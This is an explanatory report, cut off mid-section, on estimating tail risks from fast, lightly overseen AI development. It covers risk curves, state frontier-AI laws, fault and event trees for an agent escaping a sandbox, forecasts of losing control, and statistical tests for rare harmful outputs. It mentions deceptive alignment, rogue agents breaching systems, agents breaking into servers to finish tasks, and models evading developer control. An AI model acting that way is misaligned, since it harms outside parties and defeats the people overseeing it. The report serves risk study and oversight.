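# Tail risks and catastrophic failures in fast, lightly overseen AI development

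## What is a tail risk in AI development?

A tail risk is the risk of an unlikely but very damaging outcome. The term comes from statistics, where a graph of possible losses usually has a hump containing most outcomes and a thin tail containing the rare, extreme ones. Insurers and nuclear engineers studied tail risks for decades before anyone applied the idea to AI. In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, Kolt (2024) urged policymakers to plan for such events in AI as well as for harms already in view, such as biased lending software, and pointed to COVID-19 as a lesson in the harm that can come from overlooking them.

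Tail risks are hard to study in AI systems that companies build quickly and with little oversight, because nobody has long experience with these systems and each new one differs from the last. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) attributes the lack of a stable scientific consensus to the pace of technological change.

### Three questions

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced every risk analysis to three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, how bad are the consequences? An analyst answers by writing a list. Each line holds a scenario (s), its probability (p) and its damage (x), and the risk is the whole list:

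R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

For a firm that runs an AI coding assistant, one entry might be that the assistant deletes a customer's database, with a 1 in 200 chance of happening this year and a cost of $300,000. Paté-Cornell (2025) still cites the definition in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*.

A hazard, in this scheme, is a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it carries a great risk in a rowboat but a small one on the *Queen Elizabeth*. Kaplan and Garrick wrote risk as hazard divided by safeguards, so more safeguards can shrink a risk but never bring it to zero. They counted awareness as a safeguard, because a driver who knows about a hole in the road around the corner is in less danger than one who doesn't. Oversight of AI systems means the testing, monitoring and outside scrutiny that let people notice harmful behaviour and stop it, and much of this oversight is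 a safeguard of the same kind.

Kaplan and Garrick used "frequency" for the measured result of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of confidence. They defined the probability scale with an imagined basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. A person who is as sure of an event as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower gives that event a probability of 0.632. An analyst can use this method to put a number on something that has never happened, but the method doesn't make the number a good one. Aven (2010) preferred to define risk by uncertainty and to treat probability as one way of describing that uncertainty, always alongside the background knowledge behind the estimate. On that view, a probability of 1 in 100,000 based on a century of records describes a different risk from the same probability based on a guess.

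The list also leaves out whatever nobody has thought of. Critics had raised this objection to the Reactor Safety Study, an American analysis of nuclear accidents. Kaplan and Garrick agreed that such lists are incomplete but rejected the conclusion that nobody should build reactors, because the list for any alternative is equally incomplete. They proposed adding a line called "other", with its own probability. The fact that nothing in this category has happened yet is always evidence about that probability, and it is stronger the longer people have been watching. A few weeks with a new AI model without a surprise are therefore very weak evidence, unlike decades of reactor operation without one.

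### Expected loss and what it hides

People often reduce the list to one figure, the expected loss, by multiplying each outcome's probability by its damage and adding the results for all the outcomes considered. For a single scenario, this is p × x, a form that TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* describes as often used. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives the example of a language model that offers wrong medical advice 1% of the time. If the average liability claim costs $500,000, the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation. That figure is useful for a frequent harm of moderate size, since a hospital could budget with it.

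Suppose one company has a 1 in 10 chance this year of losing $10 million, and another has a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing $100 billion. Both have an expected loss of $1 million. The first company should expect a loss about once a decade, so it will find out fairly soon whether its estimate was right, and it can probably survive the loss. The second could operate for centuries without a loss and still learn almost nothing about whether its estimate was right. If the loss did occur, very few companies could pay for it, and most of the damage would fall on other people.

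Kaplan and Garrick called "probability times consequence" a misleading definition because it equates a rare disaster with a common nuisance. They wanted to replace the single number with a curve, now usually called an exceedance curve, which gives the probability that the loss will be greater than each level of damage. Analysts draw it by sorting the scenarios by damage and adding up their probabilities, starting from the worst.

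The first company's curve stays at 1 in 10 up to $10 million, then drops to zero. The second company's curve stays at 1 in 100,000 up to $100 billion, then drops to zero. The area under each curve is the expected loss, which is $1 million for both companies. Because the second curve extends 10,000 times as far as the first, engineers plot such curves on scales where each step multiplies by ten, as the Reactor Safety Study did for deaths from air crashes, dam failures and other man-made disasters.

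When there is more than one kind of damage, the risk curve becomes a surface. Kaplan and Garrick reproduced a table for a 1,000-mile train shipment of spent nuclear fuel, with the number of people exposed along one side and the dose along the other. The chance that at least one person would receive at least the smallest dose listed was about 12 in a million. The chance that 1,000 or more people would receive at least a thousand times that dose was about 2.6 in a million, a little under a quarter of the first probability.

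Most real hazards come in many sizes, and their probability falls gradually as size increases. In a heavy-tailed distribution, it falls slowly enough that very large losses account for much or most of the average. "Long-tailed" is a looser term for much the same thing; Nautilus' *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI* applies it to cases where each event is extremely rare but such events are still significant overall. Downey (2023), in *Taming Black Swans*, presented evidence of long tails in earthquakes, asteroids and stock market crashes. An average based on a few quiet years of such data will usually be too low, because the sample is missing the years that make up most of the long-run average.

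### The systems and the tests

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets a numerical threshold for the most powerful AI systems. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). A machine performing a billion billion calculations a second would take a little over three years to do that many.

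Part of the training is usually reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or a person scores each attempt, and software adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside it that determine its output) so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The model gets good at earning high scores, and if the scoring rewards a shortcut that the developer did not foresee, the model gets good at that too.

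An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to take a series of actions toward a goal, with little or no human input between steps. A chatbot writes a piece of code and waits, while an agent also runs the code, reads the error message and tries again, perhaps hundreds of times. It may also open files, send messages or log in to other computers, so its mistakes can reach the outside world before anyone has seen them. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, rogue agents from four large developers breached hundreds of corporate and government systems in 2026.

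Developers test agents in a sandbox, an isolated computer or network with no working connection to the internet or to real customers' systems, so that nothing an agent does there can cause harm outside it. This isolation is a barrier, meaning anything meant to stop a fault from becoming harm, and it works only if someone has set it up correctly.

A safety evaluation tests an AI system for dangerous abilities or habits. Evaluators might check whether a model can find and exploit a flaw in a company's network, or whether an agent will cheat on a tedious task. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists the usual subjects of evaluations at the leading laboratories: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattack, and sudden loss of control.

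### What "fast" and "lightly overseen" mean

"Fast" and "lightly overseen" are vague terms unless we specify what to measure. Speed can be measured by the time between a developer's releases and by the time testers have with a finished model before its release. Testing time can shrink even when the time between releases does not, if a developer spends longer on training but keeps the same launch date.

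Oversight is harder to quantify. One measure is the share of an AI system's activity that a person or machine reviews. This matters more than the share recorded, because a developer may log every action its agents take but have nothing in place to review the logs until something breaks. A low share of reviewed activity also lengthens the detection delay, the time between the start of a harmful behaviour and its discovery by someone able to stop it.

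The other measure is what outsiders may see and do. California requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to send a state office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. In California, developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. New York's amended RAISE Act allows 72 hours, according to the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Both states shorten the limit to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

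These duties apply narrowly. Loss of control over a model, or theft of its weights, counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. Companies mostly do not have to report near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to draw out that behaviour, and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

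Illinois has gone further with an act that the governor signed in July 2026 and that takes effect on January 1, 2027, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports. From 2028, large developers must pay for an independent audit every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent in the California or New York laws. A pre-enactment text, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives auditors access to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted documents, but lets the developer forbid copying, restrict note-taking and keep the review on its own premises. The audit clause gives no one the power to hold back a release. Yearly audits are also infrequent compared with the industry's pace of releases, since a developer that releases a model every three months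 will release four between audits.

### Where the law puts the bar

Under SB 53, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing property damage or losses of over $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident, and the model must have done one of a few things in it:

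- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition covers development, storage, use and deployment, so a laboratory accident with an unreleased model can qualify. It excludes harm from information that was already public in much the same form and harm from lawful federal government activity.

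New York and Illinois use the same thresholds as California. The agreement is recent, and the figure of 50 people has no deep theory behind it. An earlier draft of SB 53 set the bar at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. New York first wrote of "critical harm" to 100 or more, then switched to California's term and number, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Researchers often use "catastrophe" to mean something far larger. Chin gives several million deaths as an example, tens of thousands of times the legal figure, and treats existential risk, which threatens humanity's long-term potential, as a smaller category within catastrophe. Two people who disagree about the chance of an "AI catastrophe" may therefore have events of very different sizes in mind.

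The statutes set a threshold for damage but not for probability, since they don't define "foreseeable" or "material" with numbers. Of the two companies above, the one that might lose $10 million falls far below the damage threshold. The other faces a possible loss of a hundred times the threshold, if the loss is in property, but the act leaves regulators and courts to decide whether a 1 in 100,000 chance of that is "material."

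### Accident, misuse and gradual harm

SB 53's opening findings name two sources of catastrophic risk, "malicious uses and malfunctions". In misuse, someone uses a model to cause harm on purpose. In an accident, nobody intends the harm, whether or not the model broke down. Chin points out that a hazard can come from a model failing at something people want or succeeding at something they do not want. For example, an agent that breaks into a stranger's server to finish its task is competent, but the break-in is still an accident because its developer did not intend it.

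Checks on customers can stop a would-be poisoner but not an agent that the developer itself is running, so the two risks call for different safeguards. Misuse may also be less of a tail risk. The computer scientist Stephen Casper told the Harvard Gazette that "Something's eventually going to happen" and that credible risks could arise within months or a year or two. Casper, who co-wrote a study of AI-enabled terrorism that uses the same 50-casualty and $1 billion thresholds, gave no probability and acknowledged more uncertainty about biological and chemical attacks than about hacking. Chin finds that writers mostly describe the risk of extinction from AI in vague terms, with few concrete steps from present systems to disaster.

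Gradual harm fits the framework badly. Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" catastrophes, which are single abrupt events, from "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller disruptions weaken institutions, markets and public trust until a modest shock causes a collapse. None of these disruptions would look alarming on a list of separate accidents, because the danger lies in how they interact. SB 53 is also poorly suited to gradual harm. A thousand thefts by AI agents at $2 million each would total $2 billion, twice the law's property threshold, but none would meet its definition if each counted as a separate incident.

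## How do analysts calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe?

Analysts break an imagined AI accident into steps, give each step a probability and combine the results. Engineers call this probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts can't work from past cases, as insurers do with house fires, because nobody has a comparable count of AI catastrophes. Much of the method comes from the nuclear industry, where it has a mixed record.

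### Fault trees, event trees and bow-ties

To build a fault tree, an analyst writes the unwanted outcome at the top, such as "an agent under test reaches the public internet", and works backwards through its possible causes. The analyst joins causes with an OR gate if any one of them would be enough, and with an AND gate if the accident needs all of them. A badly configured firewall might be enough to let the agent out, whereas a stolen password might work only if someone has also left a remote-login service running. The analyst keeps splitting causes until each one is simple enough to measure or estimate.

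When the causes are independent, an AND gate multiplies their probabilities. An OR gate multiplies the chances that each cause does not occur and subtracts the result from one. If the firewall route has a 10% chance of being open and the password route has a 5% chance, the chance that at least one is open is 1 − (0.9 × 0.95), or 14.5%.

An event tree runs forwards. It begins with an initiating event and splits at each barrier into a branch where the barrier holds and a branch where it fails. Suppose an agent in a sandbox tries to connect to a stranger's computer. Four barriers stand in the way: the isolated network, a filter that blocks unknown addresses, a program that halts suspicious sessions, and an engineer who must approve the session before it continues. Each fails 10% of the time. Out of 10,000 attempts, about 1,000 get past the network isolation, 100 of those get past the filter,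 10 get past the monitoring program and 1 gets past the engineer:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

The one-in-10,000 figure is the chance of escape per attempt. If a company's agents make 10,000 attempts a year, it should expect about one escape in that time, and the chance of at least one is about 63%. The calculation assumes that the barriers fail independently, so that the filter still stops 90% of the attempts that get past the isolation. If one underlying condition weakens several barriers at once, which is called a common-cause failure, the true chance can be far higher.

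A bow-tie diagram joins the two trees, with the fault tree of causes on the left, the accident in the middle, and the event tree of consequences on the right. Barriers on the left prevent the accident, and barriers on the right limit the damage. In the example of the escaped agent, the address filter goes on the left, and a switch that cancels all the agent's passwords goes on the right.

### What happened with reactors

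American missile engineers developed fault trees in the early 1960s. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, combined them with event trees and applied the result to whole power stations. The study, led by the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen, estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. With 50 reactors running, that would mean one meltdown every 400 years on average, so analysts could not check the estimate by counting meltdowns.

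In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis told the commission that it could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but was sure that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. The data on component failures were thin, and the study had handled common-cause failures poorly. The group still admired the method and wanted regulators to use it more. The commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979.

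Two months later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The Reactor Safety Study had identified small leaks and operator mistakes as important sources of risk, and both played a part in the accident. The study was more useful for finding a reactor's weaknesses than for estimating how often one would fail. Risk models for AI may well have the same strengths and weaknesses, and they start with much less data.

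### Rating an AI system in bands

Aviation regulators can require catastrophic aircraft failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, because manufacturers can measure how often parts fail and combine the rates. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that an AI model has no parts with measurable failure rates. Engineers can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers whose failure rates are known, but they can't do the same with the billions of numbers inside a neural network. An AI system may also fail in a way that analysts did not anticipate. The paper compares assessing AI risk to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while it runs.

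Their response is to trade precision for coverage. Assessors work through a taxonomy of the system's features in four groups:

- capabilities, such as planning;
- domain knowledge, such as biochemistry;
- affordances, meaning the inputs and connections that let the system act, such as internet access;
- impact domains, meaning the parts of society or nature where harm would land.

Analysts take each feature, imagine it at its highest plausible level while everything else stays fixed, and ask what new harm becomes possible. They look for harm from both competence and incompetence, a distinction Chin also draws. Then they write out the chain of events from the feature to the harm, working forwards as in an event tree and backwards as in a fault tree.

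Next they rate the scenario's severity on a six-level scale. The lowest level starts at one death or $10 million of damage, and the highest at 500 million deaths or $400 trillion. California's legal threshold for catastrophic risk would usually fall in the second-lowest level, which Wisakanto and colleagues label "tragic", leaving four levels for larger disasters.

Likelihood goes into one of nine bands, most of them ten times as wide as the band below. To choose a band, the assessors multiply the probabilities along the chain, each conditional on the steps before it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous skill and a 10% chance that someone tries to misuse that skill this year. In a test, outside experts got past the safety filter 30% of the time. If a successful misuse has a 1% chance of causing the harm, the result is

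0.5 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.00015

or about 1 in 6,700. That belongs in the band from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If the last guess should have been 3% instead of 1%, the answer would be about 1 in 2,200, still in the same band. This tolerance for error is the reason for using bands at all.

A lookup table converts severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9, and a report card shows the highest level found for each group of features. Showing the highest level keeps one alarming scenario from being hidden by an average, but it also gives a system with fifty scenarios at level 6 the same reported level as a system with one. A separate table counts the scenarios. If team members still disagree after comparing their reasons, the team uses the highest estimate.

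The tool is a spreadsheet, and in 2025 it was an alpha version in initial user testing. Wisakanto and colleagues present it as groundwork for future assessments, so there is no risk figure for a working AI model to judge it by. Experts who reviewed the framework liked how it broke up complicated scenarios and asked for exercises to calibrate assessors before they start. Calibration matters because, as Wisakanto and colleagues concede, people are bad at telling low probabilities apart. An assessor with no real feel for the difference between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 500,000 can differ from a colleague by two bands, or a factor of 100.

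### From a hacking scenario to a sum of money

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) chose to model a small set of scenarios in detail. Their method produces a distribution of losses. They developed it on scenarios in which criminals and states carry out cyberattacks with AI language models.

Analysts begin by sorting possible attacks by attacker, target and type of attack. Their example lists produce 560 combinations, which they cut to a representative set by looking at past attacks and removing unrealistic pairings, such as a hobbyist against a well-guarded defence network. They then calculate the expected yearly damage for each remaining scenario by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success.

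Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 gangs each make 20 attempts a year, or 1,000 in all. Each attempt must pass three steps, with chances of 50%, 20% and 10%, so 1% succeed. Ten successes that each cause $2 million in damage add up to $20 million a year. Now suppose AI raises the three chances to 60%, 40% and 20% and draws in ten more gangs. Then 4.8% of 1,200 attempts succeed, and the yearly damage rises to about $115 million. That is nearly six times the original total, although no single input more than doubled.

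Murray and colleagues first estimate every quantity without AI, using historical attack rates where they exist, and then estimate AI's effect. They tested the first stage by sending a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities with the reasons for each, after falsifying three of the probabilities and their reasons. He objected to all three. The test involved only one expert, but it suggests that a specialist can catch bad numbers in a field with many past cases.

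The effect of AI on the chance of an attack is hard to estimate because there is little data on real attacks that depended on it. Analysts instead use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. They rank the tasks by difficulty, choose one, and ask experts to imagine an AI model that can reliably solve that task but nothing harder. The experts then estimate how likely a criminal gang with that model would be to complete a particular step of the attack. Repeating this for about five tasks, from easy to hard, gives a rough curve relating test performance to probability. The method's weakness is that each expert has to imagine how a model's performance on a test task would carry over to a real crime.

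Expert elicitation is a structured way to get numerical estimates from experts. Each expert first privately gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the truth lies between them. The group then discusses the answers, each expert privately revises their own, and the analysts combine the revised estimates. Asking for a range makes people less overconfident, and the discussion shows when two people have understood a question differently.

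A single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and hacking, and few people know both. Murray and colleagues therefore also tried using a language model to simulate five cybersecurity experts. Its estimates rose with task difficulty, as expected, and closely followed those of one of the two human groups. Switching between two benchmarks that test similar skills changed its estimates of AI's effect by at most 3.6 percentage points. This shows that the estimates are consistent, but they could still be badly biased.

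Analysts then enter the estimates into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event's probability depends on the events with arrows pointing to it. The network can represent a shared cause, such as the attacker's skill, as one item that affects several steps. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a value for every input from the experts' ranges, calculates the damage, and repeats the process many times. The spread of results gives points on an exceedance curve, such as a 10% chance that yearly damage will exceed $1 billion.

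A companion paper contains the full cyber models and their damage estimates, but the methodology paper describes the simplifications behind them. Several matter for tail risk. A network of this kind can include a "leak", a probability for routes to harm that nobody has modelled, much like Kaplan and Garrick's line for "other". Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. They also don't link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although easier crimes should attract more criminals. Their ranges describe uncertainty about the average attack, not variation between attacks. They say this probably underestimates the total when losses are heavy-tailed, and recommend modelling tail risks separately.

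Analysts' approach is most convincing for ordinary cybercrime, because they can start from the record of crimes committed without AI. They have no such baseline for loss of human control over an AI system.

### A 12.8% chance of losing control

A preprint posted in June 2026 applies a bow-tie to that harder case, estimating the chance that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070. Its median estimate is 12.8%, with a 90% interval of 11.3% to 14.4%, which is surprisingly narrow for an event that has never happened.

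On the left of the bow-tie are six threats, each with two or three barriers. One threat is deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well during training while pursuing some other goal. The preprint gives it a starting probability of 20%. Its three barriers are training the system to accept correction, monitoring its inner workings, and alignment techniques meant to keep working as systems grow more capable. They fail 60%, 50% and 45% of the time, so this threat contributes

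0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.027

or 2.7%. The same sum for all six threats gives a total of 12.4%. A Monte Carlo simulation with 1,000 runs, in which each input varies within a range, moves the median up slightly to 12.8%.

The inputs come from books, surveys, reports and online forums. According to the preprint's appendix, the ranges for many of the barriers are inferred and are not stated in any source. The 60% chance given for a sandbox failing is based partly on a forum page about role-playing games in which one person played an AI and tried to persuade another to let it out. Such games may show something about persuasion, but they are poor evidence of how often network isolation fails.

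The interval is narrow largely because the simulation draws each input independently, so a high value for one threat tends to cancel a low value for another. In the preprint's sensitivity test, moving only the six starting probabilities to the bottom of their ranges together gives a total of 8.2%, and moving them to the top gives 17.9%, both well outside the 90% interval. Setting every threat and every preventive barrier to its most favourable value gives 4.3%, and setting them all to their least favourable values gives 30.1%. Those extremes would be very unlikely if the errors in the inputs were unrelated. But the inputs come from a small set of overlapping sources, and if those sources overstate or understate the risk from AI in general, most of the inputs will be wrong in the same direction.

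Even a wider interval would cover uncertainty about the numbers but not model error, which is the possibility that the calculation has the wrong structure. The calculation assumes that there are six threats, that they don't overlap and that the barriers work independently, and any of these assumptions could be wrong. The 1978 reviewers made much the same complaint about the reactor study, whose analysts had far better data.

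Agreement with other forecasts adds little support for the result either. The preprint reports that its estimate is in line with published expert estimates, but several of those were among its inputs, so a very different answer would have been surprising.

The right side of the bow-tie has a more basic problem. The preprint reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a ten-point scale and takes this to mean that damage would be fairly modest even if humans lost control. But its formula has already multiplied the score by the 12.8% chance of losing control. Dividing by that chance gives about 14, which exceeds the scale's maximum because the formula adds up six consequences that can occur together. The low score mostly reflects the chance that humans keep control, so it can't show that the safeguards would work if they lost it.

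### What uncertain inputs do to a chain

The preprint's ranges were narrow, but *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay Bates wrote for a forecasting contest, examines what happens when people disagree widely about each step. It uses a six-step argument by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in which all six steps must happen for AI to permanently disempower humanity. Bates asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk for the probability of each step, assuming that someone invents human-level AI. The average answers were 97.2%, 72.8%, 62.5%, 85.1%, 57.0% and 87.2%, which multiply to 18.7%.

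Bates then built 5,000 artificial forecasts by picking one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplying the answers together. About half of the forecasts were below 3%, while around 5% were at 50% or more. The results were lopsided because one very low answer makes the whole product low, and no high answer can offset it. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% give about 1.3%, and a sixth step at 100% doesn't raise that figure.

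The essay's headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the 5,000 results (the 5,000th root of their product). It understates the probability of catastrophe, which is the simple average of the results. If two situations are equally likely, one with a 20% risk and the other with a 0.2% risk, someone who doesn't know which is real faces a 10.1% chance of disaster. That is the simple average, while the geometric mean is only 2%. In Bates's simulations, the simple average stayed close to the original figure, as it should when the picks are independent.

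The spread is still useful. Bates argues that money should go into finding out whether the risk is low or high, since a plan built for a medium risk might suit neither.

Bates also calls the method "incredibly brittle" when the answers are correlated, and they probably are. For example, if an optimist gives each of two steps a 10% chance and a pessimist gives each a 90% chance, averaging each step first gives 50% twice, and so 25% overall. Keeping each person's answers together gives totals of 1% for the optimist and 81% for the pessimist, which average 41%. Random mixing loses this correlation because it combines answers from different people. Murray and colleagues avoid the problem by taking all the inputs for each run of their simulation from the same expert.

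### Forecasts and the case against them

Many forecasts skip the steps and ask people directly for a probability. Bates's respondents gave an average of 23.2% when asked this way, somewhat higher than the product of their answers for the individual steps. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was 5%. A minority gave much higher answers, which raised the mean to 14.4%.

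In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for AI specialists and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events. The specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, while the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Months of discussion, with rewards for persuasive arguments, barely narrowed the gap. The philosopher Toby Ord has put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at 1 in 10, although this is not quite the same event as extinction. All these forecasts concern disasters vastly larger than the 50-casualty events in the new state laws, so none can be used as an estimate of the chance of those events.

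The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can reliably estimate a driver's risk because it can count accidents among thousands of similar drivers, known as a reference class. There is no such class for AI catastrophes. People have proposed comparisons, such as animal species that died out after humans arrived, but the resemblance is loose and different comparisons give different answers. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike without a reference class by combining physics with surveys of the sky, but nobody has a comparable theory of how an AI system would cause a catastrophe.

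That leaves the forecaster's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record on common events is very weak evidence of skill on rare ones. The usual scoring rule squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 100 events whose true chance is 1 in 10,000. Each forecast is too high by a factor of 100, but almost certainly none of the events will happen, and the total penalty will be 100 × 0.01², or 0.01. Giving 60% instead of 50% to a single election result that then doesn't happen adds 0.11 to the penalty, more than ten times as much.

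One reply is that officials who let a company release a model have treated the risk as low enough, even if they never write down a probability. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that waiting for direct evidence leads people to neglect serious risks, and that a rough estimate with stated reasons is better than the word "plausible" because others can find its errors. This is a good argument for writing estimates down but a weaker one for acting on any particular estimate, since an official who multiplied the damage by Ord's figure could justify spending 26 times as much as one who used the superforecasters' figure.

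Murray and colleagues have a better answer to the complaint about track records. If their model predicts that AI will multiply cyber damage by ten and the yearly figures don't move, the model contains an error they can look for. A claim that risk will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute. This test works because cyberattacks happen all the time. Nobody will ever be able to check a forecast of human extinction this way, but analysts can check forecasts of some of the steps that lead towards a disaster, including, since the break-ins of 2026, the chance that an agent gets out of its sandbox.

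## Can tests before release predict rare failures?

Tests before release can roughly predict some rare failures if people use the model much as the testers did and the model behaves the same way in both settings. Developers need such predictions because they can test a model thousands or perhaps millions of times, while the public may use it billions of times a day.

### Small rates and large numbers

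Suppose a model fails once in a million uses, and people use it a million times. They should expect one failure. If the uses are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or 63%. After ten million uses, it is above 99.99%. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the example of a failure that is a hundred times rarer, occurring on one prompt in a hundred million. A test with a million prompts would probably miss it, but ten billion prompts from users would set it off about a hundred times. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same conclusion, that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent once a model is in wide use.

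The true failure rate can be above zero even when tests find no failures. Statisticians set an upper limit by finding the rate at which a clean result would be very unlikely. If the rate is p, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

By this rule, 3,000 tests without a failure leave a failure rate of up to 0.1% possible at 95% confidence. At a billion uses a day, that could mean as many as a million failures a day, or none. To lower that limit to one failure a day, the developer would need three billion tests without a failure, equal to three days of public use. The rule also counts every failure equally, although a few could cause most of the damage if the damage is heavy-tailed.

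### Forecasting the worst query

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same query can get different answers. A query that got a safe answer in testing might get a harmful one in 1 attempt out of 500. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability, p. This measure is useful because it varies even among queries that all got safe answers. A query with a p of 2% is much more likely to get a harmful answer than one with a p of 1 in a million, but a simple count of failures would probably be zero for both.

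As people send more queries, the worst one they happen to send tends to get worse. Jones and colleagues forecast how much worse by converting each p to a score, using natural logarithms:

score = −log(−log p)

The score is about −2.2 when p is 1 in 10,000, about 0.4 when p is 50%, and about 4.6 when p is 99%. The score can rise without limit while p stays below 100%, so extending a line through the scores never gives an impossible probability.

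The analyst then takes the ten highest scores from the test. For each, the analyst estimates the share of all queries that would score higher. With 1,000 test queries, this is about 1 in 1,000 for the top score and 10 in 1,000 for the tenth. The logarithms of these shares often fall close to a straight line when plotted against the scores:

log(share) = a × score + b

The slope a is negative, since fewer queries exceed a higher score. To forecast the worst of n queries, the analyst looks for the score Q that only one query in n exceeds. The share is then 1/n, which gives

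log(1/n) = aQ + b

Since log(1/n) is the same as −log n, it follows that

Q = −(log n + b) / a

The last step converts Q back to a probability, p = exp(−exp(−Q)). Jones and colleagues mistakenly print the formula for Q with a minus sign before b. Schwarzer and Niekum give the correct version.

As an invented example, let a = −2 and b = −9. For 1,000 queries, log n is about 6.91, so Q is about −1.05 and p is about 6%. For 100,000 queries, log n is about 11.51, so Q is about 1.26 and p is about 75%. A developer who found that the worst of 1,000 tested queries drew a harmful answer about 6% of the time would therefore forecast that the worst of 100,000 would draw one about 75% of the time.

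The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random draws. Under fairly general conditions, that maximum follows one of three families of distributions, whatever distribution the draws came from. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, whose tail is a straight line on this scale. They justify this choice partly by analogy with how language models improve during training, so the accuracy of the forecasts is a better test of the assumption.

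### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. They used sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. In most of the tests, p was the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without generating thousands of answers.

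The forecasts were usually fairly good, with 72% falling within a factor of ten of the truth. But their average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

The straight-line fit still did better than the log-normal model that Jones and colleagues also tried, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The log-normal model's average error was 2.4 powers of ten, or a factor of about 250, and it underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they give developers a false sense of security.

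The gap between the two methods was wider for forecasts of how many queries would exceed a given p. The straight line was off by about 0.8 powers of ten, or a factor of six, and the log-normal model by 3.3 to 4, or a factor of about 2,000 to 10,000. The log-normal model's moderate errors about the highest scores led to much larger errors about how often such scores occur.

A model can also be risky when no single query is likely to draw a harmful answer. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 50,000 chance of drawing one, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 86%. Jones and colleagues found this pattern in their data, and their method forecast the combined risk from 1,000 queries with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

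Their longest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test. Forecasting a billion uses from 1,000 test queries means extending the line by a factor of a million. They expect the line to hold that far, but nobody has checked.

### When a rare kind of query is missing

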